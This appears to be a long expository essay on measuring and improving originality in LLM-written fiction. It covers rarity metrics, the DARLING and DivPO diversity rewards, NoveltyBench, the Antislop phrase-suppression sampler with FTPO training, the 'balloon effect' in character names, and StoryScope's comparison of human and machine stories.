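A style can be easy to recognise even if every phrase in it is new. Older chatbots were recognisable because they repeated exact phrases. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) counted more than fifty uses of "I began to" and 16 of "despite these challenges" in one book written by ChatGPT. Software that looks for repeated n-grams easily detects such repetition.

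Critics now complain about a habit that is harder to count. Astral Codex Ten's *Nostalgebraist's Hydrogen Jukeboxes*, a blog post about taste, discusses "eyeball kicks", flashy phrases that impress a reader for a moment. Many of its examples join something abstract to something physical. In one, by the model R1, the sound of a boy's laughter lies pooled on the floorboards like amber. The post argues that such phrases are easy to produce and impress untrained readers, but become irritating when a reader meets them every few sentences.

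The pattern's parts are interchangeable, so with 30 abstract nouns, 30 verbs and 30 household objects, a model can write 27,000 sentences of the form "grief folded the napkins". Hardly any of them will be on the web, so each would get nearly full marks for novelty of wording, but a reader would recognise the trick after about ten. Updating the reference set wouldn't help much, because even after "grief folded the napkins" is added, "regret ironed the curtains" would still count as new. An updated comparative criterion avoids the self-defeat argument only if its measure of distance can detect the feature that is spreading, and a measure of exact wording can't detect this pattern.

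Other habits are broader still. *StoryScope* (2026), a comparison of human and AI fiction, found that 81% of AI stories conveyed emotion through physical sensations and bodily metaphors. The AI stories named the emotion outright only 8% of the time, against 29% for human writers. Describing a tightening chest follows the workshop advice to show rather than tell, and models can word that description in many different ways.

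Some phrases have also gone from rare to familiar. Programmers call the compressed English of AI coding tools "Claudish", after Claude. In the University of Waterloo's *Q and A with the Experts*, the computer scientist Yuntian Deng gives "load-bearing" and "gated on" as examples. Such terms already existed in technical fields, but Claude uses them much more often and combines them in unusual ways. Deng has caught himself calling things "byte-identical". The blog post *Why is Anthropic's public writing style so unlike Claude's?* (cmart, 2026) mentions a tool that highlights phrase patterns that hardly anyone used before Claude and that now turn up everywhere. A reference set frozen before Claude's release would still count those patterns as rare, although many readers now see them as the clearest sign that a machine wrote the text.

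Rare phrasing is now largely a machine style in chat and technical writing, at least for some models. The case for fiction depends more on critics' impressions, and nobody seems to have measured how quickly readers tire of an eyeball kick. The style also varies with training. Claude Opus 5.5 used fewer of the difficult features than its predecessor, Opus 5, in 19 of the 21 comparisons that Clark and colleagues made. So readers can't treat rare wording as proof of either machine authorship or originality.

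### Rarity as an item in a rubric

There is a little evidence for giving rare wording some weight. Saakyan and colleagues analysed 450 expert verdicts on pairs of passages, in which a trained writer and a language model had each imitated a famous author. A difference of one standard deviation in the Creativity Index raised the odds that the expert preferred the higher-scoring passage by a factor of 1.66. But every pair contained one human passage and one model passage, and people tend to score higher on the index, so it may have predicted the experts' choices by distinguishing human writing from the model's.

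Correlations like this come from writing that nobody had optimised for rarity. Once a rubric rewards unseen phrases, a model can earn the credit more easily by combining furniture and abstract nouns than by writing a well-placed insult on a date. Its phrases then get rarer, but their rarity becomes a weaker sign of quality. Models that judge the results may not correct this. The researcher Christoph Heilig found that OpenAI's GPT models gave high marks to far-fetched pseudo-literary nonsense, according to The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (2026).

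A rarity count is more useful for deciding where a human reader should look. An editor who closely read only the expressions of above-average rarity would do roughly half the work, but she would miss about a quarter of the creative expressions, including perhaps the best line in the story. She would also still have to decide whether each rare phrase belonged where the writer put it.

The developer could instead limit how much credit rare wording can earn. A single flourish is refreshing, but a continuous stream of them is tiresome, as the Physics arXiv Blog observes in *AI writing has become harder to read. This is why* (2026). A rubric might therefore give credit for only one rare phrase per page, which would remove the incentive to pile them up. But a model can easily supply one per page, so nearly every rollout would soon contain one and the criterion would no longer distinguish between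 rollouts.

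## DARLING: rewarding answers that differ from a model's other answers

A training program can catch a phrase that turns up in every rollout by comparing the rollouts with one another. The reference set for each answer is then the model's other answers to the same prompt, which we can call its siblings. The program has already generated these, so it doesn't have to search the web.

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward of this kind from Meta called DARLING, short for Diversity-Aware Reinforcement Learning. A classifier groups rollouts that give essentially the same answer. Each rollout's reward is its quality score multiplied by the share of the other rollouts for the same prompt that fall outside its group.

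### When two answers count as the same

DARLING takes its definition of sameness from *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025), a test of how much a model's answers vary. Under that definition, two answers are different only if someone who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other, so two stories with the same plot and different character names count as the same answer. The researchers labelled 1,100 pairs of answers this way and trained a classifier on 1,000 of them. On the other 100, the classifier agreed with their labels 79% of the time.

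The test takes ten answers to each prompt and counts the distinct ones. Among models from 2024, GPT-4o averaged 2.88 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.76, while a far smaller Llama model averaged 6.74. In five tries at one prompt, naming a dappled-grey filly that lives in the mountains, GPT-4o suggested "Silver Mist" or "Silvermist" three times, "Luna Cascade" once and "Luna Mist" once. Eight of the researchers each suggested a different name (Jumpy, Maximus, Oolong, Winter, Teazle, Tony, Monte and Greg), though some of these are no more inspired than "Silvermist".

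When Zhang and colleagues showed three leading models their earlier answers and asked for a different one, the models' answers varied about as much as the people's. The models could produce other answers but seldom did by default.

### Why DARLING multiplies

Suppose a model writes $n$ rollouts and the group containing answer $i$ has $m_i$ members, including the answer itself. If $q_i$ is the answer's quality, its diversity and reward are

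$$D_i = \frac{n-m_i}{n-1}, \qquad r_i = q_i \times D_i$$

Li and colleagues illustrate the first formula with four answers to a request for a short joke about programming. Two of them rely on the double meaning of "bug", so each differs from only two of the other three answers and has a diversity of 2/3. The remaining two each differ from all three others and score 3/3. The table adds invented quality scores, on the assumption that one of these last two answers is nonsense.

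| Answer | Quality | Diversity | Multiplied | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pun on "bug" | 0.4 | 2/3 | 0.27 | 1.07 |
| Another pun on "bug" | 0.4 | 2/3 | 0.27 | 1.07 |
| A different joke | 0.6 | 3/3 | 0.60 | 1.60 |
| Nonsense | 0.1 | 3/3 | 0.10 | 1.10 |

Adding the scores would rank the nonsense above both puns. Multiplying them ranks it last, because its quality score is close to zero and full marks for diversity barely raise the product. Only the different joke has a product above the average of 0.31, so only that joke becomes more likely.

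The protection fails if the quality measure gives a bad answer too high a score. Suppose seven of eight rollouts tell the same good joke, with a quality of 0.8, and the eighth is a muddle with a quality of 0.2. Each copy of the joke gets a reward of 0.8 × 1/7, or 0.11, while the muddle gets 0.20. Multiplying the two scores instead of adding them made little difference in practice. When Li and colleagues put the scores on the same scale and added them, the trained model gave 5.23 distinct answers out of ten, compared with 5.49 for multiplying. They preferred multiplying mainly because it was simpler.

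DARLING avoids one form of the self-defeat argument. If the different joke spreads until seven of the eight rollouts contain it, its diversity falls from 3/3 to 1/7 under the same rule. When all eight rollouts differ from one another, each has a diversity of 1, so training favours the ones with the highest quality.

### Results

Li and colleagues trained two Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, on 10,000 requests that people had sent to ChatGPT. The table gives the number of distinct answers out of ten on NoveltyBench and the rating on EQ-Bench's creative writing test, which Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged. The ratings work like chess ratings, so a higher number means a stronger record against other models.

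| Training | 8B: distinct answers | 8B: writing rating | 70B: distinct answers | 70B: writing rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.28 | 636 | 2.95 | 737 |
| Quality reward only | 2.08 | 659 | 2.31 | 1261 |
| DARLING | 5.49 | 905 | 4.26 | 1531 |

Ordinary training removed more than half of the smaller model's variety. DARLING preserved that variety and increased it slightly, and it increased the larger model's variety substantially. The NoveltyBench figures may overstate the method's benefit, though, because Li and colleagues trained their classifier on the same labelled pairs as the benchmark's own. The model was therefore trained on a measure close to the one used to test it, and the two may share the same errors.

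The writing ratings are more independent evidence. EQ-Bench also breaks its verdicts down by criterion, and the 8B model did best on "Interesting and Original" and "Avoids Cliche" when compared with models with similar ratings. DARLING's reward includes neither criterion. One plausible explanation is that a model's less common answers are also less hackneyed.

The researchers also tried replacing the classifier with a count of four-word sequences that appeared in only one rollout. The judges rated the 8B model's writing about as good, but it gave only 3.59 distinct answers, presumably because it had learned to vary the wording more than the idea. In mathematics, the model exploited the count by switching languages or adding remarks about how hard the problem was.

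### DivPO and later methods

An earlier method, DivPO, uses a threshold instead of a product. In *Diverse Preference Optimization*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) sample a pool of answers and form two sets, one with the highest quality scores and one with the lowest. They then train the model to prefer the most unusual answer in the high-scoring set over the most typical answer in the low-scoring set. A nonsensical answer can't be preferred as long as its quality score keeps it out of the high-scoring set.

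DivPO measured how unusual an answer was in three ways: how improbable the model found it, how rare its words were in the pool, and how another language model judged it. In one task, a Llama model asked to invent people named more than 10% of them Astrid. After DivPO training, the names, home towns and jobs were up to 45.6% more diverse than after ordinary preference training. In Li and colleagues' tests on the 8B model, however, DivPO scored well below DARLING on both measures, with 4.34 distinct answers and a writing rating of 639. This may be partly because DivPO learns from only two answers in each pool.

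Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026), in *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, specify how stories should differ. A story that passes a quality threshold earns credit for differing from the model's other stories in genre, style, tone and names. The reward for genre is highest when the stories are spread evenly across nine genres. This corrects a model that writes only fantasy, but it brings back some of the weakness of a descriptive criterion, since a model could get full marks for genre by writing in each of the nine in turn.

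*RISE-RL* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) finds the rubric items that a model's rollouts keep missing and adds them to the prompt as hints. It trains the model on hinted answers that score above the unhinted average, and later removes the hints. The diversity of the model's creative writing rose by 5.8%, even though the method has no reward for diversity. A model can therefore become more varied just by trying things it had been neglecting, but under this method those things must already be in the rubric.

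### Eight different answers can all be familiar

Before DARLING training, the 70B Llama model was asked four times for a place to buy a leather wallet and answered "Amazon" every time. After training, it suggested Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy again. The new answers are more helpful to shoppers, but they are not original. Stories can also differ from each other without being original.

In April 2026, two researchers at Cornell asked small models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI to write a story, with no further instructions. Hamilton and Mimno (2026) report in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* that 88.3% of the 20,000 stories they collected contained at least one of 11 words. Three were names (Elias, Mara and Elara), seven were occupations such as keeper, clockmaker and librarian, and the last was "lighthouse", which appeared in 51.2% of the stories. More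 than half of Claude's stories were titled "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

DARLING would penalise eight copies of that story. But suppose one rollout is about Elias the keeper finding a letter, another is about Mara the clockmaker repairing a stopped town, a third is about Elara the librarian hiding a forbidden book, and the other five are stories of the same kind. The plots differ, so each story could get full marks for diversity, although anyone who had read a few dozen AI stories would find all eight familiar.

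Hamilton and Mimno looked for the source of the words in the training data of OLMo 3, the Allen Institute's model, because that data is public. "Elias" occurs about 4 times per million words in the fiction from OLMo's main training collection and 53 times per million in the stories from its later training, but 2,428 times per million in the stories the models wrote. In the later training, 3.0% of the example stories the model learned to imitate contained one of the 11 words. The share was 8.0% for the preferred stories in the preference data, which teaches a model to favour one answer over another, and 10.9% for the reinforcement learning data.

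The words are therefore more concentrated in the preference and reinforcement learning data, but still too rare there to explain why they dominate. The researchers speculate that alignment training steers models away from the many other stories in the data that contain adult content or copyrighted characters, leaving the lighthouse as a safe choice. They did not test this, and they could not inspect the other three companies' data.

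### Sameness across models

A reader tired of one chatbot's stories may find another's much the same. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, asked 25 models for 50 answers each to 100 open-ended requests. They measured similarity as one minus the semantic distance between two answers, so identical answers score 1. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as close, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, the models mostly compared it to a river, with a smaller cluster of answers about weavers.

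Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that these figures lack a suitable baseline. Two answers to the same request share a topic and a format, so they look similar even when their ideas differ. Between 20% and 32% of pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8. The original study's pairs passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so shared topic and format don't explain all of the similarity. Neither study measured how similar people's answers would be.

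Schaeffer and colleagues also collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models and had another model label what each compared time to. They found no second cluster of weavers, but 80.5% of the answers mentioned a river. The next most common comparisons were a sculptor, a pickpocket, a weaver, fire, currency, a train and a glacier. If a model answered eight requests with the river and these seven, using each once, DARLING would give it a perfect diversity score, even though these are the comparisons models make most often. They chose time because the first study had used it, and it was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, so other topics may be less predictable.

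### Measuring repeated plots

Franz Kafka's short story "Give It Up!" ends with a lost man asking a policeman the way. The policeman tells him to give it up and turns away. In *Echoes in AI*, Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 the beginning of the story and asked for 100 continuations, none of which resembles Kafka's ending. The policeman says to take the second left in 50 of them and the second right in 18, and 16 mention a bakery.

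Their Sui Generis score measures how rarely a model comes up with the same plot development. They cut a story into segments and have a model write 20 new continuations from each cut. GPT-4 then checks which of these contain something like a given later segment, ignoring details such as names. If $p_{i,j}$ is the share of continuations from the cut after segment $j$ that echo segment $i$, the score is

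$$SG_i = \frac{-\sum_{j=1}^{i-1} \lambda^j \log p_{i,j}}{\sum_{j=1}^{i-1} \lambda^j}$$

With $\lambda = 0.9$, echoes from earlier cuts count for more, because the model reached the same development with less of the story to guide it. A segment scores 0.69 if half the continuations from every cut contain it, and 3.0 if one in 20 does. Segments with no echoes score 13.82 in the published example, the value for a probability of one in a million.

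Stories by people scored much higher than those by GPT-4 or Llama 3. Llama's plots scored only slightly higher against GPT-4's continuations than against Llama's own, so the two models were repeating many of the same developments. The scores also correlated at 0.55 with readers' ratings of how surprising each segment was.

Xu and colleagues then tried to maximize the score by building one story in segments, generating 100 candidates for each segment and keeping the one that scored highest. The story scored as well as human writing when measured against 20 continuations per cut, but when measured against 100 it scored 3.8, which was 6.4 points below a human story for the same prompt. The selection had favored developments that were missing from the small sample but not from the larger one. This was a single story, but any small reference set has the same weakness. A plot that a model produces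 one time in 20 has a 70% chance of being absent from seven other answers to the same prompt, and less than a 1% chance of being absent from 100.

Larger samples are expensive. Scoring a 500-word story against 20 continuations per cut took 910 calls to a model and cost about $7 in 2025. One pass through Li and colleagues' training set would produce 80,000 rollouts, so scoring them all at that price would cost about $560,000.

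### Which outputs to compare with

An answer's siblings, the model's other answers to the same prompt, are the easiest reference set to obtain. Comparing an answer with them shows when a model repeats itself within one prompt, but not when it repeats itself across prompts. If a character named Elias appeared in exactly one of the eight stories written for every prompt, none of that story's siblings would include him, yet he would still be in 12.5% of the model's stories.

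Comparing an answer with the model's past output could catch this, if the comparison included answers to other prompts. *Creative Priming* (Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes diversity, which is how far apart a set of answers are, from deviation, which is how far they are from a reference set of answers to the same prompt. Eight stories can differ widely from one another and still all be variations on a familiar one.

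The researchers train a small model to write a hint for each prompt, while a second model, which training leaves unchanged, writes the answers. This is meant to escape what they call the "creative paradox", which is closely related to the self-defeat argument. Out of 64 answers per prompt, an average of 22.8 were good, distinct from one another and far from the reference answers. Two methods that trained the answering model directly, one of them DARLING, averaged 16.4 and 7.6. The test favored the new method, because neither of the other two rewarded moving away from the reference answers. As with any fixed reference set, comparison with these past answers would also fail to catch a habit that the model picked up later.

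Comparing a model's stories with other models' output would show that the river and the lighthouse are common, even if the model had only just started using them. A developer would have to pay for a large sample of that output and update it whenever rivals released new models. The comparison would suit a magazine whose editors receive stories from many different chatbots, but it could also penalise a good idea merely because another company's model had it first.

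Human work is the obvious reference set for detecting borrowed plots, such as the Australian pupil's retelling of *Eragon*, but it would give the wrong result for the lighthouse stories. In the 2,700 contemporary novels that Hamilton and Mimno used for comparison, "clockmaker" occurs about once in ten million words and "Elara" almost never, so a clockmaker called Elara would look highly original if judged against those novels alone.

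## Antislop: compiling and enforcing a list of overused phrases

The name Elara looks original next to human novels only because people almost never use it, but language models use it constantly. A developer who wants fresher stories can therefore penalise whatever a model writes far more often than people do. Software can compile this negative criterion without anyone having to describe a good story.

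*Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) presents software that compiles a list of one model's overused words and phrases, blocks them while the model writes, and then trains the model to stop producing them.

### Compiling the list

The model first writes 2,000 pieces in response to creative-writing prompts from Reddit. The software counts every word, pair of words and triple of words in them, leaving out small words such as "the" and "against". It then compares each pattern's frequency with its frequency in human text:

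$$\rho(p) = \frac{f_{\text{model}}(p)}{f_{\text{human}}(p)}$$

For Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small open model from Google, the ratios included these:

| Pattern | Ratio to human text |
|---|---|
| "Elara" | 85,513 |
| "unsettlingly" | 3,833 |
| "shimmered" | 2,882 |
| "heart hammered ribs" (as in "his heart hammered against his ribs") | 1,192 |
| "voice trembling slightly" | 731 |

These figures are ratios, so they don't show how often a phrase appears. If people write "Elara" once in 100 million words, a model with this ratio writes it about 855 times per million, which would be hard to miss. Hamilton and Mimno found a rate of the same order of magnitude, 1,221 per million, in stories from four other models. But a phrase with a ratio of 1,000 could have gone from once in a billion words to once in a million, which hardly any reader would notice.

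The ratio also depends on the human text used for comparison. For pairs and triples of words, Paech and colleagues used Reddit stories and out-of-copyright books. For single words they used wordfreq, a table of word frequencies that covers many kinds of writing besides fiction. Novelists write "nodded" and "whispered" more often than journalists, so a high ratio for such words may partly reflect the genre rather than the model. Both words were among the 120 most overused for more than two-thirds of the 67 models profiled, and "flickered" was on the list for all but one.

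In the settings for a list of 2,000 items, the software takes the top 1,000 words, 500 pairs and 500 triples, so the list fills up however well the model writes. The software reserves 480 of the places for patterns that don't occur in the human text, where calculating the ratio would require dividing by zero. These patterns are on the list because the model repeats them, but they would tend to score well on a measure of n-gram novelty because nobody seems to have written them before.

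Paech and colleagues recommend having a person check the list before using it, because such a comparison could also flag a legitimate dialect or a minority style.

### Blocking a phrase while the model writes

The easiest way to enforce a list is to put it in the prompt and tell the model to avoid the phrases on it. This is unreliable, partly because mentioning a word can make the model more likely to use it. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined cases in which a model used a word it had been told to avoid, and found that naming the word had made it more probable in just over a quarter of them.

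A developer who controls the model can instead set the probability of certain tokens to almost zero. But a token may be only a piece of a word. If a model writes "catatonic" as "cat" followed by "atonic", banning the first token also rules out "cat", "catalogue" and any other word that the model begins with that token.

The Antislop sampler avoids this by waiting until the whole phrase has appeared. It then goes back to the phrase's first token, lowers that token's probability and draws again:

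$$p_{\text{new}} = p_{\text{old}} \times 10^{-10s}$$

The developer chooses the strength $s$, between 0 and 1. At $s = 0.1$ the sampler divides the probability by 10, at $s = 0.3$ by 1,000, and at $s = 1$ by 10 billion, which amounts to a complete ban. Before drawing again, the sampler also discards any token much less probable than the leading one, so that the replacement makes sense.

Suppose a story has reached "Once upon a time, Princess" and the model gives "Elara" a probability of 0.70, "Nadia" 0.12, "Freya" 0.10 and "Isolde" 0.08. By contrast, in an example from the paper, a user has asked for an essay on tapestry weaving, and after "The art of" the model gives "Tapestry" a probability of 0.99 and the next most probable token, "Mural", only 0.0005. In both cases the sampler discards tokens less than a tenth as probable as the most probable one.

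| Strength $s$ | Probability divided by | Chance of "Elara" | Chance of "Tapestry" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 70% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 19% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 1,000 | 0% | about 66% |

At $s = 0.1$, the probability of "Elara" drops to 0.07, compared with a total of 0.30 for three other names. At $s = 0.3$ it drops to 0.0007, far below a tenth of Nadia's 0.12, so the sampler discards it. "Tapestry" remains the likely choice at $s = 0.1$ because even a tenth of its original probability is far higher than the probability of "Mural". At $s = 0.3$ the two are close enough that the sampler chooses "Mural" about a third of the time (ignoring even less likely words), and the essay may then open on the wrong subject. If the sampler draws the listed word a second time, it keeps the word, since otherwise it could loop forever.

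Paech and colleagues tested this by asking for stories that had to use a listed phrase exactly three times. At a strength of 0.4, the sampler allowed the required phrases but removed about 90% of listed phrases from ordinary stories.

A soft ban like this partly answers the objection that a fresh story may contain a few stock phrases. But the sampler allows a phrase when the model has no likely alternative, which has little to do with whether the phrase works in that passage. A pompous character might say "a profound sense of loss" to comic effect, and the sampler would treat those words the same way in a lazy description.

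### Training the model to avoid the phrases

Going back and redrawing slows the sampler. A list of 1,000 items cut writing speed by 69%, and a list of 8,000 cut it by 96%, so a story took about 25 times as long. Paech and colleagues regard these as worst cases because few people would need such long lists, but the delay is still a good reason to change the model itself.

They do this with a method called Final Token Preference Optimization, or FTPO. Each time the sampler blocks a phrase, the software saves a training example with three parts:

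- the text up to that point, such as "Once upon a time, Princess"
- the rejected token, which would have begun the listed phrase ("Elara")
- the chosen tokens, several alternatives that the model also found plausible ("Madelyne", "Nadia", "Freya" and "Isolde")

If the model had no plausible alternative, the software saves nothing, according to Paech, in *Auto-Antislop*, the guide to the software.

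Training then adjusts the model's logits, the raw scores that it converts into probabilities. The loss, which training minimizes, has three terms. One penalizes every chosen token whose logit does not yet exceed the rejected token's by a set margin. The standard margin is 2 points, which makes the chosen token $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as probable as the rejected one. Once a token reaches the margin, its penalty disappears and training stops widening the gap.

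Another term loosely holds the scores of the rejected and chosen tokens near their original values. It doesn't penalize shifts of up to half a point, and beyond that the penalty grows with the square of the excess. The remaining term holds the rest of the vocabulary much more tightly and penalizes any shift. Training is meant to change the names the model gives princesses without changing the probability of "walked" or "the".

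The looser restraints matter for the quality of the writing. GPT-5 scored the untreated model's writing at 67.8 out of 100. Effectively removing the point at which training stops pushing lowered the score to 19.6, and the model repeated single words. Removing the loose tie lowered it to 39.7. With a much stronger tie the score was 69.7, but training removed only 56% of the listed patterns.

### How much each method removes, and at what cost

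For comparison, Paech and colleagues trained the same model on the same examples with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a standard way to make a model favour one answer over another. The table gives the writing score, followed by the share of listed patterns that training removed.

| Training method | 2,000 patterns | 4,000 patterns | 8,000 patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTPO | 68.9 (92%) | 67.3 (90%) | 67.5 (83%) |
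| DPO | 63.0 (82%) | 58.2 (81%) | 54.6 (81%) |

FTPO hardly affected the writing score, whereas DPO lowered it more as the list grew and removed fewer of the listed patterns than FTPO did. The sampler did best, removing all the listed patterns and scoring slightly above the untreated model. Simple token banning was already unusable with 2,000 patterns. With 8,000, the score fell to 28 because the ban blocked so many ordinary words that the model made spelling mistakes, repeated itself and became incoherent.

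FTPO also left the model's performance in mathematics and general knowledge nearly unchanged. It removed 89% of a 1,000-item list from a Mistral model but only 66% from Llama 3.3 70B, which degraded easily and needed gentler training. Liquid AI has since used a version of the method outside fiction, in *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization*. On hard mathematics and programming problems, it cut the share of answers in which a model got stuck repeating itself from 10.2% to 1.4%.

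However, GPT-5's scores are weak evidence of originality, because its instructions asked about spelling and grammar, formatting, coherence, consistency, repetition and overall quality. The scores do show that a model can lose thousands of overused phrases without its prose badly deteriorating, which is an achievement given the results of the other methods. A second measure, of vocabulary variety, stayed between 95% and 101% of its original level, so the model had stopped using the listed words without drawing on a noticeably wider range of others.

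A developer could use the same list as a rubric item, giving a few points to any story that avoids the listed phrases. Nearly every story would soon earn those points, which is mostly what the developer wants for clichés.

### What takes Elara's place

The example replacements for "Elara" aren't very fresh. Nadia is a common enough name, and a reader could guess Freya and Isolde, which have been names of goddesses or princesses for centuries. The replacements are predictable because the software chooses the tokens the model itself ranks next, and training then makes those tokens more likely.

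In the invented example, a complete ban on "Elara" raises the chance of "Nadia" from 12% to 40%. A hundred stories that used to contain 70 Elaras would now contain about 40 Nadias. An editor who read them all would see slightly less repetition, but would soon want to ban "Nadia" too.

Paech and colleagues expected something like this. Their software can profile the model again after the first ban and extend the list, in order to "catch slop that emerges after the initial set is banned", according to a note in the settings. But the settings for the 2,000-item list add no new items in later rounds. The suppression figures also count only the original patterns, so they would be the same whether the model had replaced "Elara" with one name or a hundred.

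They did profile a treated model again, to compare its most overused words and phrases with those of other models and several human authors. The treated Gemma was closer to the human authors than any other model was, which counts against the idea that it had simply swapped one set of machine phrases for another. But the comparison covers only which patterns are most overused, not how heavily the model uses them.

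Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*. They collected 44,782 stories in four languages from 20 models or model versions, with each story built around five small pictures or their names. In one condition, they gave each model a list of the 20 names it had used most and told it to avoid them.

To measure the effect, they calculated the chance that two characters picked at random from a model's stories share a name. If name $i$ belongs to $c_i$ of the $N$ characters, this is

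$$\frac{\sum_i c_i(c_i-1)}{N(N-1)}$$

For example, if 25 of 100 characters are called Elara and the rest all have different names, the chance that two characters picked at random share a name is 600 in 9,900, or 6.1%. If a ban replaces the Elaras with 12 Hemlocks and 13 names that nobody else has, the chance drops to 132 in 9,900, or 1.3%, all of it due to Hemlock, which wasn't a problem before. A researcher who counted only Elaras would conclude that the repetition had gone.

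The real averages were similar:

| Source of the repetition | No instruction | 20 names banned |
|---|---|---|
| Names the model already overused | 7.0% | 0.2% |
| Other names | about 0.3% | 1.4% |
| Total | 7.3% | 1.6% |

Mozo Quesada and colleagues call this the balloon effect, because squeezing the distribution in one place makes it bulge in another. Gemma switched to the name Hemlock, a Mistral model to Veyra and a Qwen model to Zog. The paper describes the new names as concentrating "just as heavily" as the old, but its own figures show less concentration after the ban. The share of characters given a model's most common name fell from more than a fifth to 8%.

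The ban also led the models to make names up. In English, the share of characters whose first names appear in American birth records fell from 52% to 20%. In German, the share whose first names appear in a register of Berlin newborns fell from 43% to 9%. Llama 3.3 70B had seldom named its characters, but after receiving a list of forbidden names, it called 78 of them Zorvath and 73 Zephyrine. Its stories became more repetitive, presumably because the instruction drew attention to naming.

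These models got their list in the prompt, so the results might not carry over to a model trained to avoid its clichés. But the study also included a larger Gemma trained with FTPO, and it showed the same pattern, with names on its training list becoming rarer and others more common. When the researchers banned this model's 20 most common names, Fitzwilliam became the most common, with 51 appearances. However, FTPO was the only treatment they tried that reduced repetition in how sentences begin. It halved this repetition in English but left the most common Spanish opening as frequent as before.

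A treated model therefore develops new habits, at least with names, although they seem weaker than the old ones. Nobody has run the loop for many rounds to find out whether the habits keep getting weaker or the model runs out of sensible names.

### A list that updates itself

The obvious remedy is to keep extending the list, and Mozo Quesada and colleagues automated this for names. A model writes a story with blanks for the characters' names, then proposes five sets of names and gives each set a probability. A program scores each name by how often the model used it in the past or in the current run, whichever is higher. In the strictest version, the program rejects any set containing a name that scores 2% or more and picks the most probable set that remains. It then adds the chosen names to the counts it uses for later stories.

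In effect this is a comparative criterion with an updated reference set. The chance of a shared name fell from 7.3% to 0.4%, and the share of real names stayed much closer to normal than under the fixed list. Most of the reduction came from asking for five sets of names and choosing between them at random, according to their stated probabilities. That step used no memory of earlier stories and had already lowered the chance to 0.8%, which updating the reference set then halved.

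Even this method missed some repetition. When the program penalised repeated names less strictly, "Kaelen" became the most common name in several models' output. In the strict version, some models kept "Kaelen" and changed the surname from Voss to Thorne or Vane. Measures of exact wording can also miss such substitutions.

Readers also did not find the stories more creative. Three people compared pairs of stories without knowing which method had produced each one. A majority preferred one story over the other in ten of the pairs comparing the strict method with no treatment, and they judged the untreated story more creative in seven of those. With so few pairs this could easily be chance, and one of the three was a study author, but the comparison gives no evidence that fixing the names makes a story more creative.

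Hamilton and Mimno's results suggest why. In 49% of their stories, a name, an occupation and a place from a list of 61 common words appeared together. If a developer bans the name Elias, the character is still likely to be a lighthouse keeper with a different name. The developer can ban lighthouses too, but by the same reasoning the next model may overuse another setting, such as windmills.

### What a list of phrases leaves out

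In his notes on the treated Gemma, Paech warns that the method targets words and phrases, not "stylistic or thematic slop". The software can handle some broader patterns, such as "It's not X, it's Y", if a user describes them in a notation for searching text. In one model, the sampler then removed every instance of that form. But somebody has to notice such a habit and work out how to describe it. A search for images that attach an abstract noun to a piece of furniture would be hard to write.

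People who complain about slop often mean more than overused phrases. In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) asked 19 people with backgrounds including writing, journalism, linguistics and philosophy to define slop. Seven mentioned repetition, the fault that a phrase list addresses. Nine mentioned irrelevance, and others complained of factual errors, incoherence, padding and a lack of substance.

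The researchers grouped the answers under seven faults: low information density, irrelevance, factual errors, bias, poor structure, incoherence and the wrong tone. Repetition falls under structure. Professional copy-editors then marked these faults in news articles and short answers to questions, and judged whether each text was slop overall. All seven faults made a text more likely to be judged slop, and irrelevance, low density and tone had the strongest effects. A program with a list of phrases would catch few of these faults, since it can't tell whether a sentence is relevant.

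The editors often highlighted the same passages, but they agreed on the overall verdict barely more often than chance. Language models did worse. The editors called about a third of the texts slop, while GPT-5, using the same guide, called only 8% slop and found about one in eight of the texts that people had objected to. The study didn't cover fiction, where irrelevance can be a virtue. Still, it suggests that "contains no slop" would be nearly as hard to apply as "is original" unless the developer narrowed it to a list of phrases, and that such a list would leave out most of what the experts meant.

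The best evidence on how human and machine fiction differ beyond phrasing comes from *StoryScope*. It took 10,272 published short stories by people, used a model to infer a writing prompt for each, and gave the prompts to five language models. The resulting collection had 61,608 stories, averaging nearly 5,000 words. Language models compared a sample of the stories and proposed 304 features, such as how far the story jumps about in time or whether the narrator explains the theme. Another model recorded these features for every story, and a statistical program learned to use them to tell human stories from machine ones.

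When the program used only the 257 features that concern narrative rather than style, it scored 93.2% on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising human and machine stories. Adding the style features raised this to 96.0%. The researchers then tried something close to a thorough phrase ban by having a model find and rewrite the clichés, purple prose and similar faults in 278 stories by Gemini. The program's score fell only from 95.5% to 93.9%, because the edits hadn't changed the plots.

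Some of the differences are large:

| Feature | Machine stories | Human stories |
|---|---|---|
| Narrator explains the theme | 77% | 52% |
| No subplots | 79% | 57% |
| Protagonist's choices resolve the plot | 69% | 46% |
| Refers to specific texts or authors | 24% | 47% |

*StoryScope* also uses rarity as a stand-in for originality, measuring how far each story is from the 25 stories with the most similar features. The human story was the most unusual of the six written to the same prompt in 58% of cases, compared with 17% expected by chance. This comparison somewhat favours the human stories, because machine stories outnumber them five to one and so have more near neighbours. But the human stories were also about 22% more spread out around their own average than the machine stories were around theirs, which the imbalance can't explain. The human stories had a further advantage because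 publishers had already selected them.

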